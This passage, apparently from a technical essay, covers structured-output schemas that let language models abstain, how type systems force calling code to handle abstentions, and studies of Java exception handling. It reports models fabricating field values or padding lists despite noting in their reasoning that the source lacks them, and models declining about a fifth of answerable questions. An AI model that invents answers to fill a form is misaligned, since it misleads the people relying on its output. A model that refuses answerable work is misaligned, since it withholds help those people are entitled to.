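The padding was also hard to detect. Under the enforced minimum, about 80% of the surplus entries were real text from the document that didn't answer the question. Checking that each entry occurs in the source is a common safeguard, but about half of the surplus entries passed this check when the schema showed a minimum without enforcing it. Letting a model reason before answering didn't help. Qwen3.5-9B usually wrote in its reasoning that the document had too few items, but padded the list anyway.

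Constrained decoding can also reduce correct abstentions even when the schema permits abstaining. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models a request and ten tools, and asked them to name the right tool or answer "None". Half of the 400 test items had no suitable tool. Lee then restricted the output to the ten names plus "None", so the models could still abstain. Abstention got clearly worse in four of the six combinations of model and language, and clearly better in none. The largest drop in the share of correct abstentions was 29.5 percentage points, for the smallest model in English. Tool choice improved in all six combinations, so an integrator who checked only overall accuracy would see a gain. These models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the effect may be smaller in large commercial models.

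Models can differ sharply. *SilentProbe* (2026) gave models a tool with twenty parameters, including some whose values they couldn't know, such as a marker for the next page of results. Two models filled in such a parameter in all 125 of their calls, while five others never did in 72 calls. The prompt can matter just as much. *PEN-STACK* (2026) tested three models on genome engineering planning tasks with six fields whose values only specialized software could compute. The models invented 97% to 100% of the values with a naive prompt and 0% to 2% with a coached one. With Usman's results, this suggests that an instruction to abstain works when the output has a place for the abstention and often fails when it doesn't.

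The more recent *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, has 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams, some with missing or contradictory evidence. Its output schema includes a true-or-false field named `abstain` and a field for the state of the evidence. The right decision was to abstain on 668 questions and to answer the other 2,514.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
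|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 21% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 23% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16% | 26% |

When the schema gave them a proper place to abstain, the best commercial models rarely failed to do so when they should have. But they also declined about a fifth of the questions they could have answered, which would send many ordinary tickets at the support desk to a person. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage, because Shan and colleagues used them to draft the questions and reference answers, although people checked every one. The two Qwen models abstained more often when the evidence was sufficient than when it wasn't, so their `abstain` field was misleading.

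GPT-5.5's stated reasons were less reliable than its decisions. It chose the correct answer option on 86.83% of the questions but correctly identified the state of the evidence on only 38.50%. Since it usually abstained at the right times, many of these errors must have been between "supported" and "missing", two states that both allow an answer. Confusing them does little harm if the program only needs to know whether to use the answer, but it would matter if the program used the state to decide whether to search for a missing file.

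After Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B on similar examples, it abstained on 89% of the questions where it should have, up from 23%, and needless abstentions fell from 27% to 11%. Given these results, Usman's view that training determines whether a model abstains under a schema looks plausible, although EviBench doesn't test schemas without an abstention field.

### Rewriting the ticket schema

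This is the support desk's original schema in the form OpenAI accepts:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An integrator might try to allow abstentions by making the field optional. OpenAI doesn't permit this. In its structured output mode every field must be required, and the model returns a value for each one. To imitate an optional field, the integrator lets its value be null:

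```json
"customer_sentiment": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative", null]
}
```

When a field has a list of allowed values, null has to appear in both that list and the field's type, because under the usual rules of JSON Schema a value must satisfy both. OpenAI's example, a temperature unit, adds null to the type but leaves it out of the list, so it would not allow a null under those rules. OpenAI's software may accept null anyway, but including it in the list removes the doubt.

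A null records that there is no answer but not why. The desk could add a second field for the reason, but then the model could return both a sentiment and a reason for not giving one. EviBench has this weakness, so Shan and colleagues have to count an output as a violation if it supplies a value when it should abstain, even if `abstain` is true. A cleaner design uses `anyOf` in JSON Schema to make the model choose between two kinds of object, one with an answer and one with a reason.

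OpenAI doesn't allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, which must be a single object. It does allow it further down, so the integrator has to wrap the choice in a field, here named `result`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "customer_sentiment": {
              "type": "string",
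              "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"]
            }
          },
          "required": ["customer_sentiment"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "no_answer_reason": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["no_transcript", "no_customer_speech", "unclear"]
            }
          },
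          "required": ["no_answer_reason"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model now chooses between answering and abstaining when it writes the field name. After `no_answer_reason`, the grammar permits only the three reasons, so the output can't also contain a sentiment. "Neutral" no longer has to cover missing transcripts. The second reason covers the call that is just eleven minutes of hold music, and the desk can limit its search for recordings to calls marked `no_transcript`. Given the results for evidence states in EviBench, the desk should check a sample of these reasons by hand before relying on them.

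The prompt should explain when to use the abstention value. In the clinical study *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), for example, the fields for hospital discharge summaries accept "yes", "no" or "not_documented". The prompt tells the model not to default to "no" when the note doesn't mention something, and that many fields will correctly be "not_documented". The desk could give the same instructions for "neutral".

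Wrapping every field in this way may not work for large forms. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models to extract data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the providers' structured output modes. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, even though these modes are supposed to guarantee validity. Most of the net loss came from one 31-field résumé schema, which all three providers rejected as unsupported. The models are about a year old and the providers may have relaxed their limits, but every `anyOf` makes a schema more complex. For a form with hundreds of fields, nulls are probably the safer choice.

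Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that a model having trouble can skip a field or return null when the schema is only in the prompt, whereas enforcing the schema leaves "no room for graceful degradation." They didn't test this explanation separately, and enforcement had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly.

Before adopting a new schema, the desk needs a test that rewards abstentions. Ferguson and colleagues' scoring method distinguishes a missed value from one invented for an empty field. An unrelated benchmark of the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), gives credit for a correct null and penalizes an invented value in both of its main scores. A test set with only tickets that have transcripts would show no benefit from the new schema, and might show a small loss from needless abstentions.

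Some developers would rather have the provider supply the signal. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a user of OpenAI's structured output asked for refusals for reasons other than safety. The user's program extracted data from images, and the model was supposed to refuse if an image contained nothing to extract. The `no_answer_reason` field meets most of this request without any change by OpenAI, but SDKs and frameworks won't recognize the field the way they could recognize a standard signal.

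### Blocking unsupported answers from outside

An integrator can also leave the model's output alone and check it afterward. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with a gate, a separate program that blocks answers with too little support. The gate calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- A is the share of three repeated outputs that agree with each other.
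- P measures how similar the output remains when the question is rephrased.
- C is the share of the output's main words that occur in the source material.

The support deficit is S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and the gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. Hintsanen tested this on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). With the gate alone, the models still answered 18% to 24% of the questions improperly. The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other, because a model that picks one side and sticks to it looks well supported. Combining the gate with the instruction reduced the rate to 0% to 4%.

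Most of that improvement came from the instruction. For the two GPT-4o models, the instruction alone had already reached 0%, so the gate added nothing in this test. But on another 100 questions without source material, the gate raised GPT-3.5-turbo's correct abstentions from 62% to 100%. The instruction and gate together also abstained on one in ten answerable questions with the GPT-4o models. The combination needed about 22 model calls per question, which would be 22,000 calls a night for the desk.

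The gate would also miss the desk's main problem. Suppose the original schema makes the model return "neutral" for every empty transcript. The repeated outputs all agree, so A is 1, and rephrasing the question doesn't change them, so P is also 1. C is 0 because the word can't occur in an empty transcript. S is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, well below the threshold, so the gate lets the answer through. Hintsanen designed the gate for factual questions with free-text answers, and a closed list makes guesses look consistent.

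*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a check that suits forms better. One model call fills in every field, as the schema requires, and a second lists whatever relevant information it finds in the document. If the first call returns a value for a field and the second finds nothing for that field, the program assigns that value lower confidence. On an untranscribed ticket, the second call should find the customer's number and the date but no sentiment. The check takes two calls per document, however many fields there are. It works because the second call, unlike the first, can leave things out.

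A stricter SDK won't protect the desk if its schema and checks both stay the same. The SDK could give `customer_sentiment` a precise type with three possible values, and the compiler could require the program to handle all three. The program would compile, and the 50 untranscribed tickets would still go into the database with a sentiment the model had to make up.

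## How types and checked errors compel the calling code

Suppose the support desk adopts the new schema, and the model returns a `no_answer_reason` for all 50 tickets that lack a transcript. The integrator's program still has to handle those outputs sensibly. Several programming languages can reject a program that ignores them, though they differ in what they reject and how much extra code they require.

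### One ticket call in four languages

In each example, a function named `classify` sends a ticket to the model. The integrator's first version of the calling code saves the sentiment but doesn't handle abstentions.

Java has checked exceptions:

```java
class AbstentionException extends Exception { ... }

Sentiment classify(Ticket ticket) throws AbstentionException { ... }

void processTicket(Ticket ticket) {
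    save(ticket, classify(ticket));   // rejected
}
```

The `throws` clause declares that `classify` may end in an abstention instead of returning a sentiment. Oracle's *Chapter 11. Exceptions*, part of the Java specification, requires the calling method to either catch the exception or declare it in its own `throws` clause. `processTicket` does neither, so it won't compile.

The compiler enforces this check because `AbstentionException` extends `Exception`. If it extended `RuntimeException` instead, it would be an unchecked exception and the faulty code would compile. Java's designers exempted runtime exceptions from the check because many ordinary operations can cause them, and the compiler usually can't establish that they won't occur. Oracle explains that having to declare them all "would simply be an irritation to programmers."

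Checked exceptions also fit badly with some common ways of writing Java. An integrator might process the tickets with `tickets.stream().map(t -> classify(t))`, which applies an unnamed function (a lambda) to each one. The compiler rejects this too, and adding a `throws` clause to the surrounding method doesn't help, because the type that `map` expects has no such clause. The integrator has to catch the exception inside the lambda. Similarly, if a framework defines a common `classify` method for all providers without a `throws` clause, no provider's version may throw a checked exception.

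In Rust, `classify` can return a result type, whose value is either a success or an error with a reason:

```rust
fn classify(ticket: &Ticket) -> Result<Sentiment, NoAnswer> { ... }

match classify(&ticket) {
    Ok(sentiment) => save(&ticket, sentiment),
}                                     // rejected
```

A `match` must be exhaustive, which means it needs a branch for every possible form of the value. This one has no branch for `Err`, the form that contains the reason, so compilation fails with an error that names the missing case. Passing the whole `Result` to `save` also fails, because `save` accepts only a `Sentiment`. Rust's option type, `Option<Sentiment>`, is either `Some` with a sentiment or `None`. It compels handling in the same way, but `None` can't contain a reason, so the program couldn't distinguish a missing transcript from hold music.

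In TypeScript, a union type can copy the two kinds of object in the desk's schema:

```typescript
type TicketResult =
  | { customer_sentiment: "positive" | "neutral" | "negative" }
  | { no_answer_reason: "no_transcript" | "no_customer_speech" | "unclear" };

save(ticket, result.customer_sentiment);   // rejected
```

The compiler reports that `customer_sentiment` does not exist on `TicketResult`, because one of the type's two alternatives lacks it. If the integrator first tests `"no_answer_reason" in result` and returns when the test is true, only the sentiment alternative remains, and the compiler accepts the line. TypeScript's *Discriminate Types* uses the same test to separate error responses from ordinary ones.

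An SDK author could instead define one object in which both fields are optional, but this gives weaker protection. TypeScript's handbook explains that the compiler flags a possibly missing optional field only if the project has turned on the `strictNullChecks` setting. The union causes an error with or without that setting. OpenAI's older response format, with `content` and `refusal` next to each other in one message, resembles the optional-field design.

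TypeScript also needs some help to notice an unhandled reason. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. TypeScript Recipes* calls such gaps "errors of omission" and notes that the compiler doesn't always catch them. The usual remedy uses `never`, a type that has no values:

```typescript
switch (result.no_answer_reason) {
  case "no_transcript":      return findRecording(ticket);
  case "no_customer_speech": return markSilent(ticket);
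  default:
    const unhandled: never = result.no_answer_reason;   // rejected
    return unhandled;
}
```

The cases don't cover "unclear", so it remains possible in the `default` branch, and the compiler rejects the assignment because "unclear" isn't a `never`. If the cases covered all three reasons, none would remain in that branch and the assignment would be valid.

Python starts the equivalent program without reporting an error. If `classify` returns a `NoAnswer` object, Python passes it to `save`, which may raise an error or store the object as text, depending on the database code. A `match` with no branch for "unclear" does nothing when an unclear ticket arrives, and the program continues with the next line.

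A separate type checker such as mypy or Pyright can find both mistakes before the code runs, if the integrator has annotated the functions with types. For the missing branch, Python's *Unreachable Code and Exhaustiveness Checking* recommends ending the `match` with a call to `assert_never`, which works like the `never` assignment in TypeScript. In an example from *Python type hints* (2022), a function returns portion sizes for cow, almond and cashew milk but omits oat, and mypy reports an error at the `assert_never` line. Mypy and Pyright can also check every `match` for missing branches without needing this call, but the integrator may have to turn the check on. In mypy it is an error code, `exhaustive-match`, and in Pyright it is a setting that is on by default only in strict mode.

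### The two-function rule

These mechanisms have a common core. Let A be the type of answers, B the type of abstentions, and A + B the type whose values are either one or the other. The integrator wants to turn the output of `classify` into some third type C, such as a value for the database. That takes one function for answers and one for abstentions:

f : A → C and g : B → C

The program applies f if it receives an answer and g if it receives an abstention. Conversely, every function from A + B to C consists of such a pair:

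(A + B → C) ≅ (A → C) × (B → C)

An integrator who has written only f can't apply it to the output of `classify`, because that output may not be an A. An exhaustive match applies the same rule to any number of alternatives. If the desk later adds "refused" as a fourth reason, every exhaustive match over the reasons needs another branch before it will compile, so the compile errors effectively list the places the integrator has to update.

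The rule requires g to exist but doesn't restrict what it does, so g may be a constant function, which returns the same value for every abstention. In Rust, the method `map_or_else` takes both functions, while `map_or` accepts a plain value in place of g. The even shorter `classify(&ticket).unwrap_or(Sentiment::Neutral)` treats every abstention as neutral and compiles without a warning.

The desk has three reasons for abstaining. If the database column accepts positive, neutral, negative and null, there are 4³ = 64 possible functions from reasons to column values. The compiler accepts all 64, but only one stores null for all three reasons. The other 63 store a made-up sentiment for at least one reason.

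The count is worse if the column forbids nulls, because C then has only three values and all 3³ = 27 possible functions assign a made-up sentiment to every abstention. To avoid this, the integrator would have to stop the program, skip the row or send the ticket somewhere else. Typing the output of `classify` correctly is therefore not enough, because C also needs a way to represent an abstention.

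### Passing an abstention up through the program

A checked exception gives the caller the same two alternatives as a result type. A Java method that returns a `Sentiment` and declares `AbstentionException` either returns an A, the `Sentiment`, or throws a B, the exception. The code after the call serves as f, and the `catch` block serves as g. Unlike a result type, a checked exception has a default g. If the integrator's method declares the exception and has no `catch` block, Java passes the exception to that method's caller.

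Passing an abstention on is often right. The function that calls the model may have no access to the transcription queue, while a function two or three levels up does. But every function in between has to carry the abstention, and the work this takes varies a lot:

| Form | Each intermediate function's signature | Each call inside it | If the integrator forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, checked exception | Add a `throws` clause | No change | Compile error |
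| Rust, result type | Return a `Result` | Add `?` | Compile error when the code uses the sentiment |
| TypeScript, union | Add the abstention to the return type | Test for it and return it | Compile error when the code uses the sentiment |
| Python, or Java with an unchecked exception | No change | No change | The exception passes up automatically |

Suppose `runNight` calls `processLine`, which calls `processTicket`, which calls `classify`, and `runNight` handles the abstentions. In Java, the two functions in the middle each need only a `throws` clause. In Rust, both return types change, both functions have to wrap their normal return values in `Ok`, and both calls need the `?` operator, which unwraps a success and immediately returns an error to the caller. In an example from Rust's documentation, a function that creates a file and writes three lines to it needs a `match` and three `if`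 statements to pass errors on by hand, or four uses of `?`.

The question mark also lets a reviewer see which calls may end the function early. In a Java method with ten calls and a `throws` clause, the reader has to look up each call to find out which can throw the exception. Unchecked exceptions require the least work, but abstentions then appear in none of the signatures, so an integrator can easily be unaware of them.

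Checked forms take more work to use as the number of functions between the model call and the code that can handle the abstention grows. When the chain is long, integrators have a reason to stop the exception early with an empty `catch` block or to declare the vague `throws Exception` everywhere, and studies of real code have measured how often they do.

Passing everything to the top can also do damage. If no function catches the abstention within the loop, the first untranscribed ticket ends the nightly run, and the desk gets no sentiments for the tickets after it. In Rust, a program that has classified all 1,000 tickets can call `collect` to gather them into a single result, which is an error if any ticket had one. The desk then gets one abstention and no sentiments. If the program calls `flatten` first, which keeps the successes and discards the errors, the desk gets 950 sentiments and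 no record of the other 50 tickets. Both versions compile. Sorting the successes and errors into two lists is better but takes a few more lines.

### Results that the caller may not drop

The two-function rule applies only when the caller uses the output. Suppose `processTicket` both classifies the ticket and saves the sentiment. It has nothing to return on success, so the integrator may call it on a line of its own and ignore the result.

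Rust discourages this by marking `Result` with the attribute `#[must_use]`. If the program ignores a returned result, the compiler prints the warning "unused `Result` that must be used" and adds that the value may be an error. Rust's documentation explains why with the example of a function that writes a message and whose returned result is the only sign that the write failed. The program still compiles unless the team has told the compiler to treat such warnings as errors. The message also suggests writing `let _ =` before the call to ignore the value, which silences the warning but leaves a mark that a reviewer can see.

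Linear types are stricter because a program must consume each value of a linear type exactly once, so it cannot discard one. Suppose an SDK gave abstentions a linear type and offered only two functions that consume them, `queueForTranscription` and `recordMissing`. The compiler would then reject `unwrap_or(Sentiment::Neutral)` or any other constant g, because a constant function discards its argument. Each of the 50 abstentions would have to reach one of those two functions, and the desk could check that the 950 sentiments and 50 abstentions add up to 1,000 tickets.

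Linear types are the only mechanism here that restricts what g does with the abstention, but the integrator could still call `recordMissing` and then save neutral as well. They also combine awkwardly with exceptions, because an exception can interrupt the program before it consumes the value. Haskell's main compiler offers linear types as an optional extension, but most integrators can't readily use them, because Java, TypeScript and Python don't have them and Rust lets a program drop a value without consuming it.

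### Conditions that weigh evidence

A union of answers and abstentions has no obvious place for a low-confidence answer, such as a sentiment label with a 55% chance of being right. One solution is a type that holds a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) presents such a type, built mainly for sensor readings.

They started from a problem much like the ignored refusal field. The location interface on Windows phones returned a latitude, a longitude and an error estimate. Of the 100 most popular Windows Phone applications, 22% used the location, but only 5% of those read the error estimate, and only one, Pizza Hut's, acted on it.

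With `Uncertain<T>`, the location library returns a distribution over possible positions. Arithmetic on distributions gives more distributions, so a speed calculated from two positions is also a distribution. A comparison such as `Speed > 60` yields the probability that the speed is above 60, which Bornholt and colleagues call evidence. An `if` statement with this comparison takes the branch if the probability is above 0.5. The developer can set a higher threshold, for example with `(Speed > 60).Pr(0.9)`. To estimate the probability, the software draws random samples in small batches and stops when the result is clearly above or below the threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of samples.

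Take their example of a speeding ticket on a road with a 60 mph limit. If each position is accurate to 4 meters, the calculated speed has a 95% interval of 12.7 mph. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.7 / 1.96 = 6.5 mph. For a driver who is actually doing 57 mph, the chance of a reading above 60 is

Pr(Z > (60 − 57) / 6.5) = Pr(Z > 0.46) ≈ 32%,

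where Z is a standard normal variable. This matches the figure that Bornholt and colleagues calculated, so a program that compares the plain reading with 60 would fine nearly a third of such drivers.

Suppose the reading is 63 mph and the program has no other information about the driver's speed. The evidence that the driver is speeding is Pr(Z > (60 − 63) / 6.5), or about 68%. The default condition is true, so the driver gets a ticket. With a threshold of 0.9 the condition is false, because reaching 90% takes a reading of about 68.3 mph. A driver doing 57 would produce a reading that high only 4% of the time. But the stricter threshold also misses more speeders. A driver doing 65 would get a ticket 31% of the time, compared with 78% under the default.

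Developers can benefit from the new type without changing their `if` conditions. Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2015), in a follow-up also titled *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;*, tested a fitness application that was supposed to warn users moving faster than 7 mph. On a 15-minute walk, the ordinary version gave 30 false warnings. With the new type and the same `if` statement it gave four, and with a threshold of 0.9 it gave none.

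The type does not compel much, though. A developer can call `E()` to extract the average and continue with a plain number. In C#, the language of the main implementation, an `if` statement silently applies the 0.5 threshold. A Swift version seems stricter. According to *Uncertain⟨T⟩*, a comparison there yields an `Uncertain<Bool>`, which the developer must convert before using it in an `if` statement, because Swift accepts only an ordinary true or false there.

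The program can also leave the case where it should abstain unhandled. With a reading of 63, the evidence is 68% for speeding and 32% against. If the program issues a ticket when the evidence for speeding reaches 90% and clears the driver when the evidence against reaches 90%, neither branch runs. Bornholt and colleagues point out that this can happen, but the compiler doesn't require a branch to handle it.

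That gap would bring back the original fault at the support desk. Suppose sentiment is a score of −1, 0 or +1, and the program records negative if `(score < 0).Pr(0.9)`, positive if `(score > 0).Pr(0.9)`, and neutral otherwise. It would record neutral for the sarcastic customer, who has a 55% chance of being negative, and for the ticket with no transcript, for which the restricted model might give neutral 60%, negative 30% and positive 10%. Raising the threshold would send more doubtful tickets to neutral, so the program would need a separate outcome for too little evidence. It would also need accurate probabilities, which the type can't supply.

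### Where the guarantee stops

A compiler checks a program against its declared types. A model's output arrives from a server as JSON text after compilation, and it may not match those types. In TypeScript, the line `JSON.parse(text) as TicketResult` makes the compiler treat the parsed value as a `TicketResult`, but nothing checks the value when the program runs.

If the desk adds "wrong_language" to its schema but forgets to update the program, the new reason reaches the `default` branch that the compiler had judged unreachable. The pattern in TypeScript's handbook returns the unexpected value from that branch, so the calling function receives the text "wrong_language" where it expected something else. Python's `assert_never` raises an error instead, which is safer. A TypeScript integrator can get the same protection by throwing an exception in the `default` branch.

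Some SDKs check the data when it arrives. OpenAI's Java SDK has a separate class for refusals, documented in OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal*. The class has a `validate()` method and a `refusal()` method that throws an exception if the field has an unexpected type, while `_refusal()` returns the raw JSON. These checks happen at run time, so the compiler guarantees only that the integrator has written code for the declared forms.

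A type also cannot mark the refusals that Claude writes itself, which Anthropic delivers as ordinary text. Even a Rust SDK with a strict result type would return such a refusal as `Ok` unless something examined the text first.

In Python, the team also has to annotate its functions and block deployment while the type checker reports errors. By default, mypy doesn't check the body of a function without annotations, so a hurried integrator can avoid the check by leaving them out.

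Wildcard branches weaken the check in every language. A final `default:` in TypeScript or `_ =>` in Rust matches anything that the earlier branches don't, so the match is always exhaustive. If the wildcard returns neutral, the compiler reports no error when the desk adds a fourth reason. Sarj's Python coding rule *prefer-match-assert-never* therefore treats a silent wildcard as an error. A wildcard that raises an exception is much less dangerous, but the integrator learns of the new reason only when a ticket triggers it.

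Providers can also make wildcards unavoidable by keeping their lists of reasons open. Anthropic reserves the right to add new values to list-like outputs without releasing a new version of its API. That lets it introduce a stop reason without waiting for every client to upgrade, but library authors must then decide how to handle unrecognized values.

One option is a closed list of reasons why Claude stopped writing. A Rust library for calling Claude defines six in *StopReason*. Integrators can match each one, and the compiler will catch any they omit. But Anthropic now lists a seventh, for when Claude fills its context window. The library would presumably fail to decode that response, and the integrator would lose whatever Claude had written.

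The TypeScript SDK for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, uses an open list of stop reasons. An early version, in Strands Agents' *Type Alias StopReason*, named seven reasons, but not "refusal". A later version, in Strands Agents' *StopReason*, named eleven, including "refusal", and the current version names sixteen. All three also accept any other `string`, so old programs keep working when a new reason appears.

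The same openness prevents exhaustive matching. Even if an integrator writes a branch for each of the sixteen reasons, the type still allows other strings, so the assignment to `never` always fails. The integrator has to replace it with a general `default` branch, and the compiler can then no longer report a missing case. A program written for the version with seven reasons could therefore treat refusals as answers and still compile with all three.

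By contrast, Strands Agents' *strands.event_loop.streaming* shows that the toolkit's Python SDK uses a closed list of seven reasons, which also omits "refusal". A type checker can verify that an integrator has handled all seven, but Python doesn't enforce the list at run time, so an unlisted reason could still get through.

In a compromise used by another Rust library, `StopReason` has the same six reasons as the closed list, plus `Other` for anything it doesn't recognize. An exhaustive match then needs a branch for `Other`, so the integrator at least has to consider unknown reasons. But the library doesn't preserve the original text. If Anthropic introduced a stop reason for missing evidence, an integrator with an old version couldn't distinguish it from any other new reason.

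OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers through one API, keeps the text of values that its SDK doesn't define. Its *Reason* type permits "max_output_tokens", "content_filter" or an `Unrecognized<string>`, a separate type for such values. OpenRouter uses the same design for the finish reasons of chat responses.

| Design | An unknown reason arrives | The compiler can report a forgotten named reason |
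|---|---|---|
| Closed list in Rust | Decoding probably fails | Yes |
| Rust list with `Other` | The program gets `Other` without the text | Yes |
| `Unrecognized<string>` in TypeScript | The program gets the text, marked as unknown | Yes |
| Any string in TypeScript | The program gets the text, unmarked | No |

With OpenRouter's type, the integrator can assign the remaining value in the `default` branch to `Unrecognized<string>` instead of `never`. This compiles if the other branches cover every named reason. If the integrator upgrades to an SDK version that names a new reason, the assignment fails to compile until the integrator adds a branch for that reason. An old program can still receive reasons introduced after it was written, and the code in its `default` branch determines what it does with them.

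## What programmers do when checked exceptions force them to respond

Java has had checked exceptions since its first release in 1996, so many programmers have had to respond to a possible error before their code would compile. An SDK that threw a checked exception for every abstention would put integrators in the same position. Several research teams have counted the different ways Java programmers respond, using code written up to about 2017 that mostly deals with failures such as missing files and lost connections.

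### What 12 million catch blocks contain

The largest count is by Kery, Le Goues and Myers (2016), in *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions*. They used Boa, a research tool that holds a searchable copy of code from the sharing site GitHub, to collect 11.6 million try blocks with 12.3 million catch blocks attached. They left out test code, where catching everything is often reasonable. Nearly all the catch blocks were short (98% had fewer than ten statements), and many did very little:

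| The catch block contains | Share of catch blocks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4% |
| Only a command to print the stack trace | 10% |
| Only a log entry | At least 10% |
| Only a `return` | 5% |

Together these make up about 37% of all catch blocks, but they aren't equally bad. An empty block discards the exception and leaves no record of it. A stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the exception occurred, helps a programmer who is watching the screen, but nobody watches the support desk's nightly run. A log entry remains for someone to find later, and it may be enough if the failure has no other consequences.

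Returning a value from a catch block is more suspect, because half of the values returned were `false` or `null`, which often have an ordinary meaning elsewhere in the program. If a method catches the desk's `AbstentionException` and returns `null`, Java lets its callers use that value without any check, and the compiler no longer forces them to handle the abstention.

Programmers were also vague about what they caught. In 26% of cases they caught `Exception`, the general type that covers nearly everything a program might reasonably catch. Kery and colleagues read 50 of these handlers and most often saw a call to a web server or a database, with one handler for anything that might go wrong. A call to a model is usually a call to a web server, so an integrator who followed this habit would treat an abstention, a lost connection and a bug in the program's own code the same way.

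The 12.4% figure is not an estimate for professional code because, as Kery and colleagues point out, GitHub holds everything from major open-source systems to student homework. The compiler also did not require all of these catch blocks, since programmers can catch unchecked exceptions too.

### Handlers that the editor wrote

Some of these blocks may hardly reflect a decision. When a Java programmer calls a method that throws a checked exception, editors such as Eclipse offer to add the missing handler. The standard text is a "TODO" comment followed by `e.printStackTrace()`, and 10% of the catch blocks only print the stack trace. Kery and colleagues suggest that many programmers accepted the text and never came back to it. They couldn't confirm this because Boa's copy of the code omits comments, including any leftover "TODO" notes.

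Suppose the desk's integrator accepts the editor's offer:

```java
try {
    save(ticket, classify(ticket));
} catch (AbstentionException e) {
    // TODO
    e.printStackTrace();
}
```

On a ticket with no transcript, `classify` throws the exception before it returns a sentiment, so `save` never runs. The handler swallows the abstention but doesn't substitute a false value. The morning chart uses only the 950 tickets with transcripts and correctly shows that 20% of customers are unhappy, but it doesn't show that 50 tickets are missing.

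To use the sentiment after the `try` block, the integrator has to declare the variable before the block. The compiler then rejects any later use, because the variable might have no value after an abstention. The quickest way to clear this second error is to initialize the variable to `Sentiment.NEUTRAL`, but then all 50 tickets go into the database as neutral. The catch block is the same in both versions, so counting bad catch blocks doesn't show whether the data has a gap or a false entry.

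Programmers also reuse their own handlers. Kery and colleagues found that two catch blocks from the same file were 65% alike on average, compared with 18% for blocks from the same project and 7% for blocks from unrelated projects. Reuse is often sensible, since related code fails in related ways, but it means that the first handler an integrator writes for an abstention may well become the pattern for the rest.

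### How far the other counts agree

Asaduzzaman, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues (2016) found the same habits in *How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?*. Among five bad practices, the most frequent was catching a general exception type, followed by leaving a block empty. Their data also came from Boa's copy of GitHub, so the study is largely a second look at the same code. One team gives the size of the dataset as 274,000 Java projects, and the other as nearly 8 million repositories. The larger number would mean only 1.5 try blocks per repository, so it probably includes many repositories with no Java code.

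Asaduzzaman and colleagues also divided developers into five levels of experience by number of commits. The most experienced group ranked highest on most of the bad practices. This suggests that experienced developers write empty handlers too. It is poor evidence that experience makes programmers careless, since they may simply have written more code.

A third study from the same conference, by Nakshatri, Hegde and Thandra, found that 20% of handlers did nothing and 84% caught `Exception` or the even more general `Throwable`, according to Wilson's (2016) review, *Java Exception Handling*. The 20% is within the range of other counts. The 84% is hard to reconcile with the 26% that Kery and colleagues found for `Exception`, especially since Nakshatri's team probably used Boa too. The two figures may measure different things. Wilson wanted to compare the studies but couldn't find an open copy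 of Kery's.

Counts from well-known projects are more useful here because they exclude the homework. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (de Pádua and Shang, 2017) analyzed nine Java projects, including the Spring web framework and four parts of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. Across the projects, 2.6% to 31% of catch blocks were empty, with a median of 4.9%. Between 2% and 34% caught general types such as `Exception`, which also makes the 84% look like an outlier.

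Across all nine projects combined, 10.8% of the catch blocks are empty, not far below the figure for GitHub as a whole. But about half of the empty blocks are in one project, the core of Eclipse's Java tools, and without it the share falls to 6.4%. Commercial code seems to vary just as widely. *Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling* (Monperrus, Germain de Montauzan and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier count of 2% to 26% in Java's standard library and six closed-source applications.

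### Exceptions that programmers pass on

A programmer can respond to a checked exception by catching it or by declaring it and leaving it to the caller. Kery and colleagues found that 38% of try blocks passed an exception on in some form, and they concluded that programmers mostly handle exceptions where they arise. However, they sampled only try blocks, and a method that just adds a `throws` clause doesn't need one, so their sample misses the simplest way of passing an exception on.

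Passing exceptions on with `throws` clauses is very common in large projects. The nine Java projects that de Pádua and Shang studied had 22,855 `throws` clauses and only 9,446 catch blocks. In Lucene, a search library, Monperrus and colleagues found 4,765 methods that declared `IOException`, Java's usual exception for failed reading and writing, and 456 places that caught it. These counts overstate how many separate decisions programmers made, because one exception can pass through many methods that each declare it. Still, only about 3% of all the catch blocks and `throws` clauses in the nine projects were empty catch blocks, which discard the exception without doing anything about it.

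Passing an exception on can also weaken the check. A method can declare `throws Exception`, which gives its callers almost no information. Of the 32 Java applications and libraries that Monperrus and colleagues studied, 27 did this at least once. Scarab, an issue tracker, did it in 525 methods.

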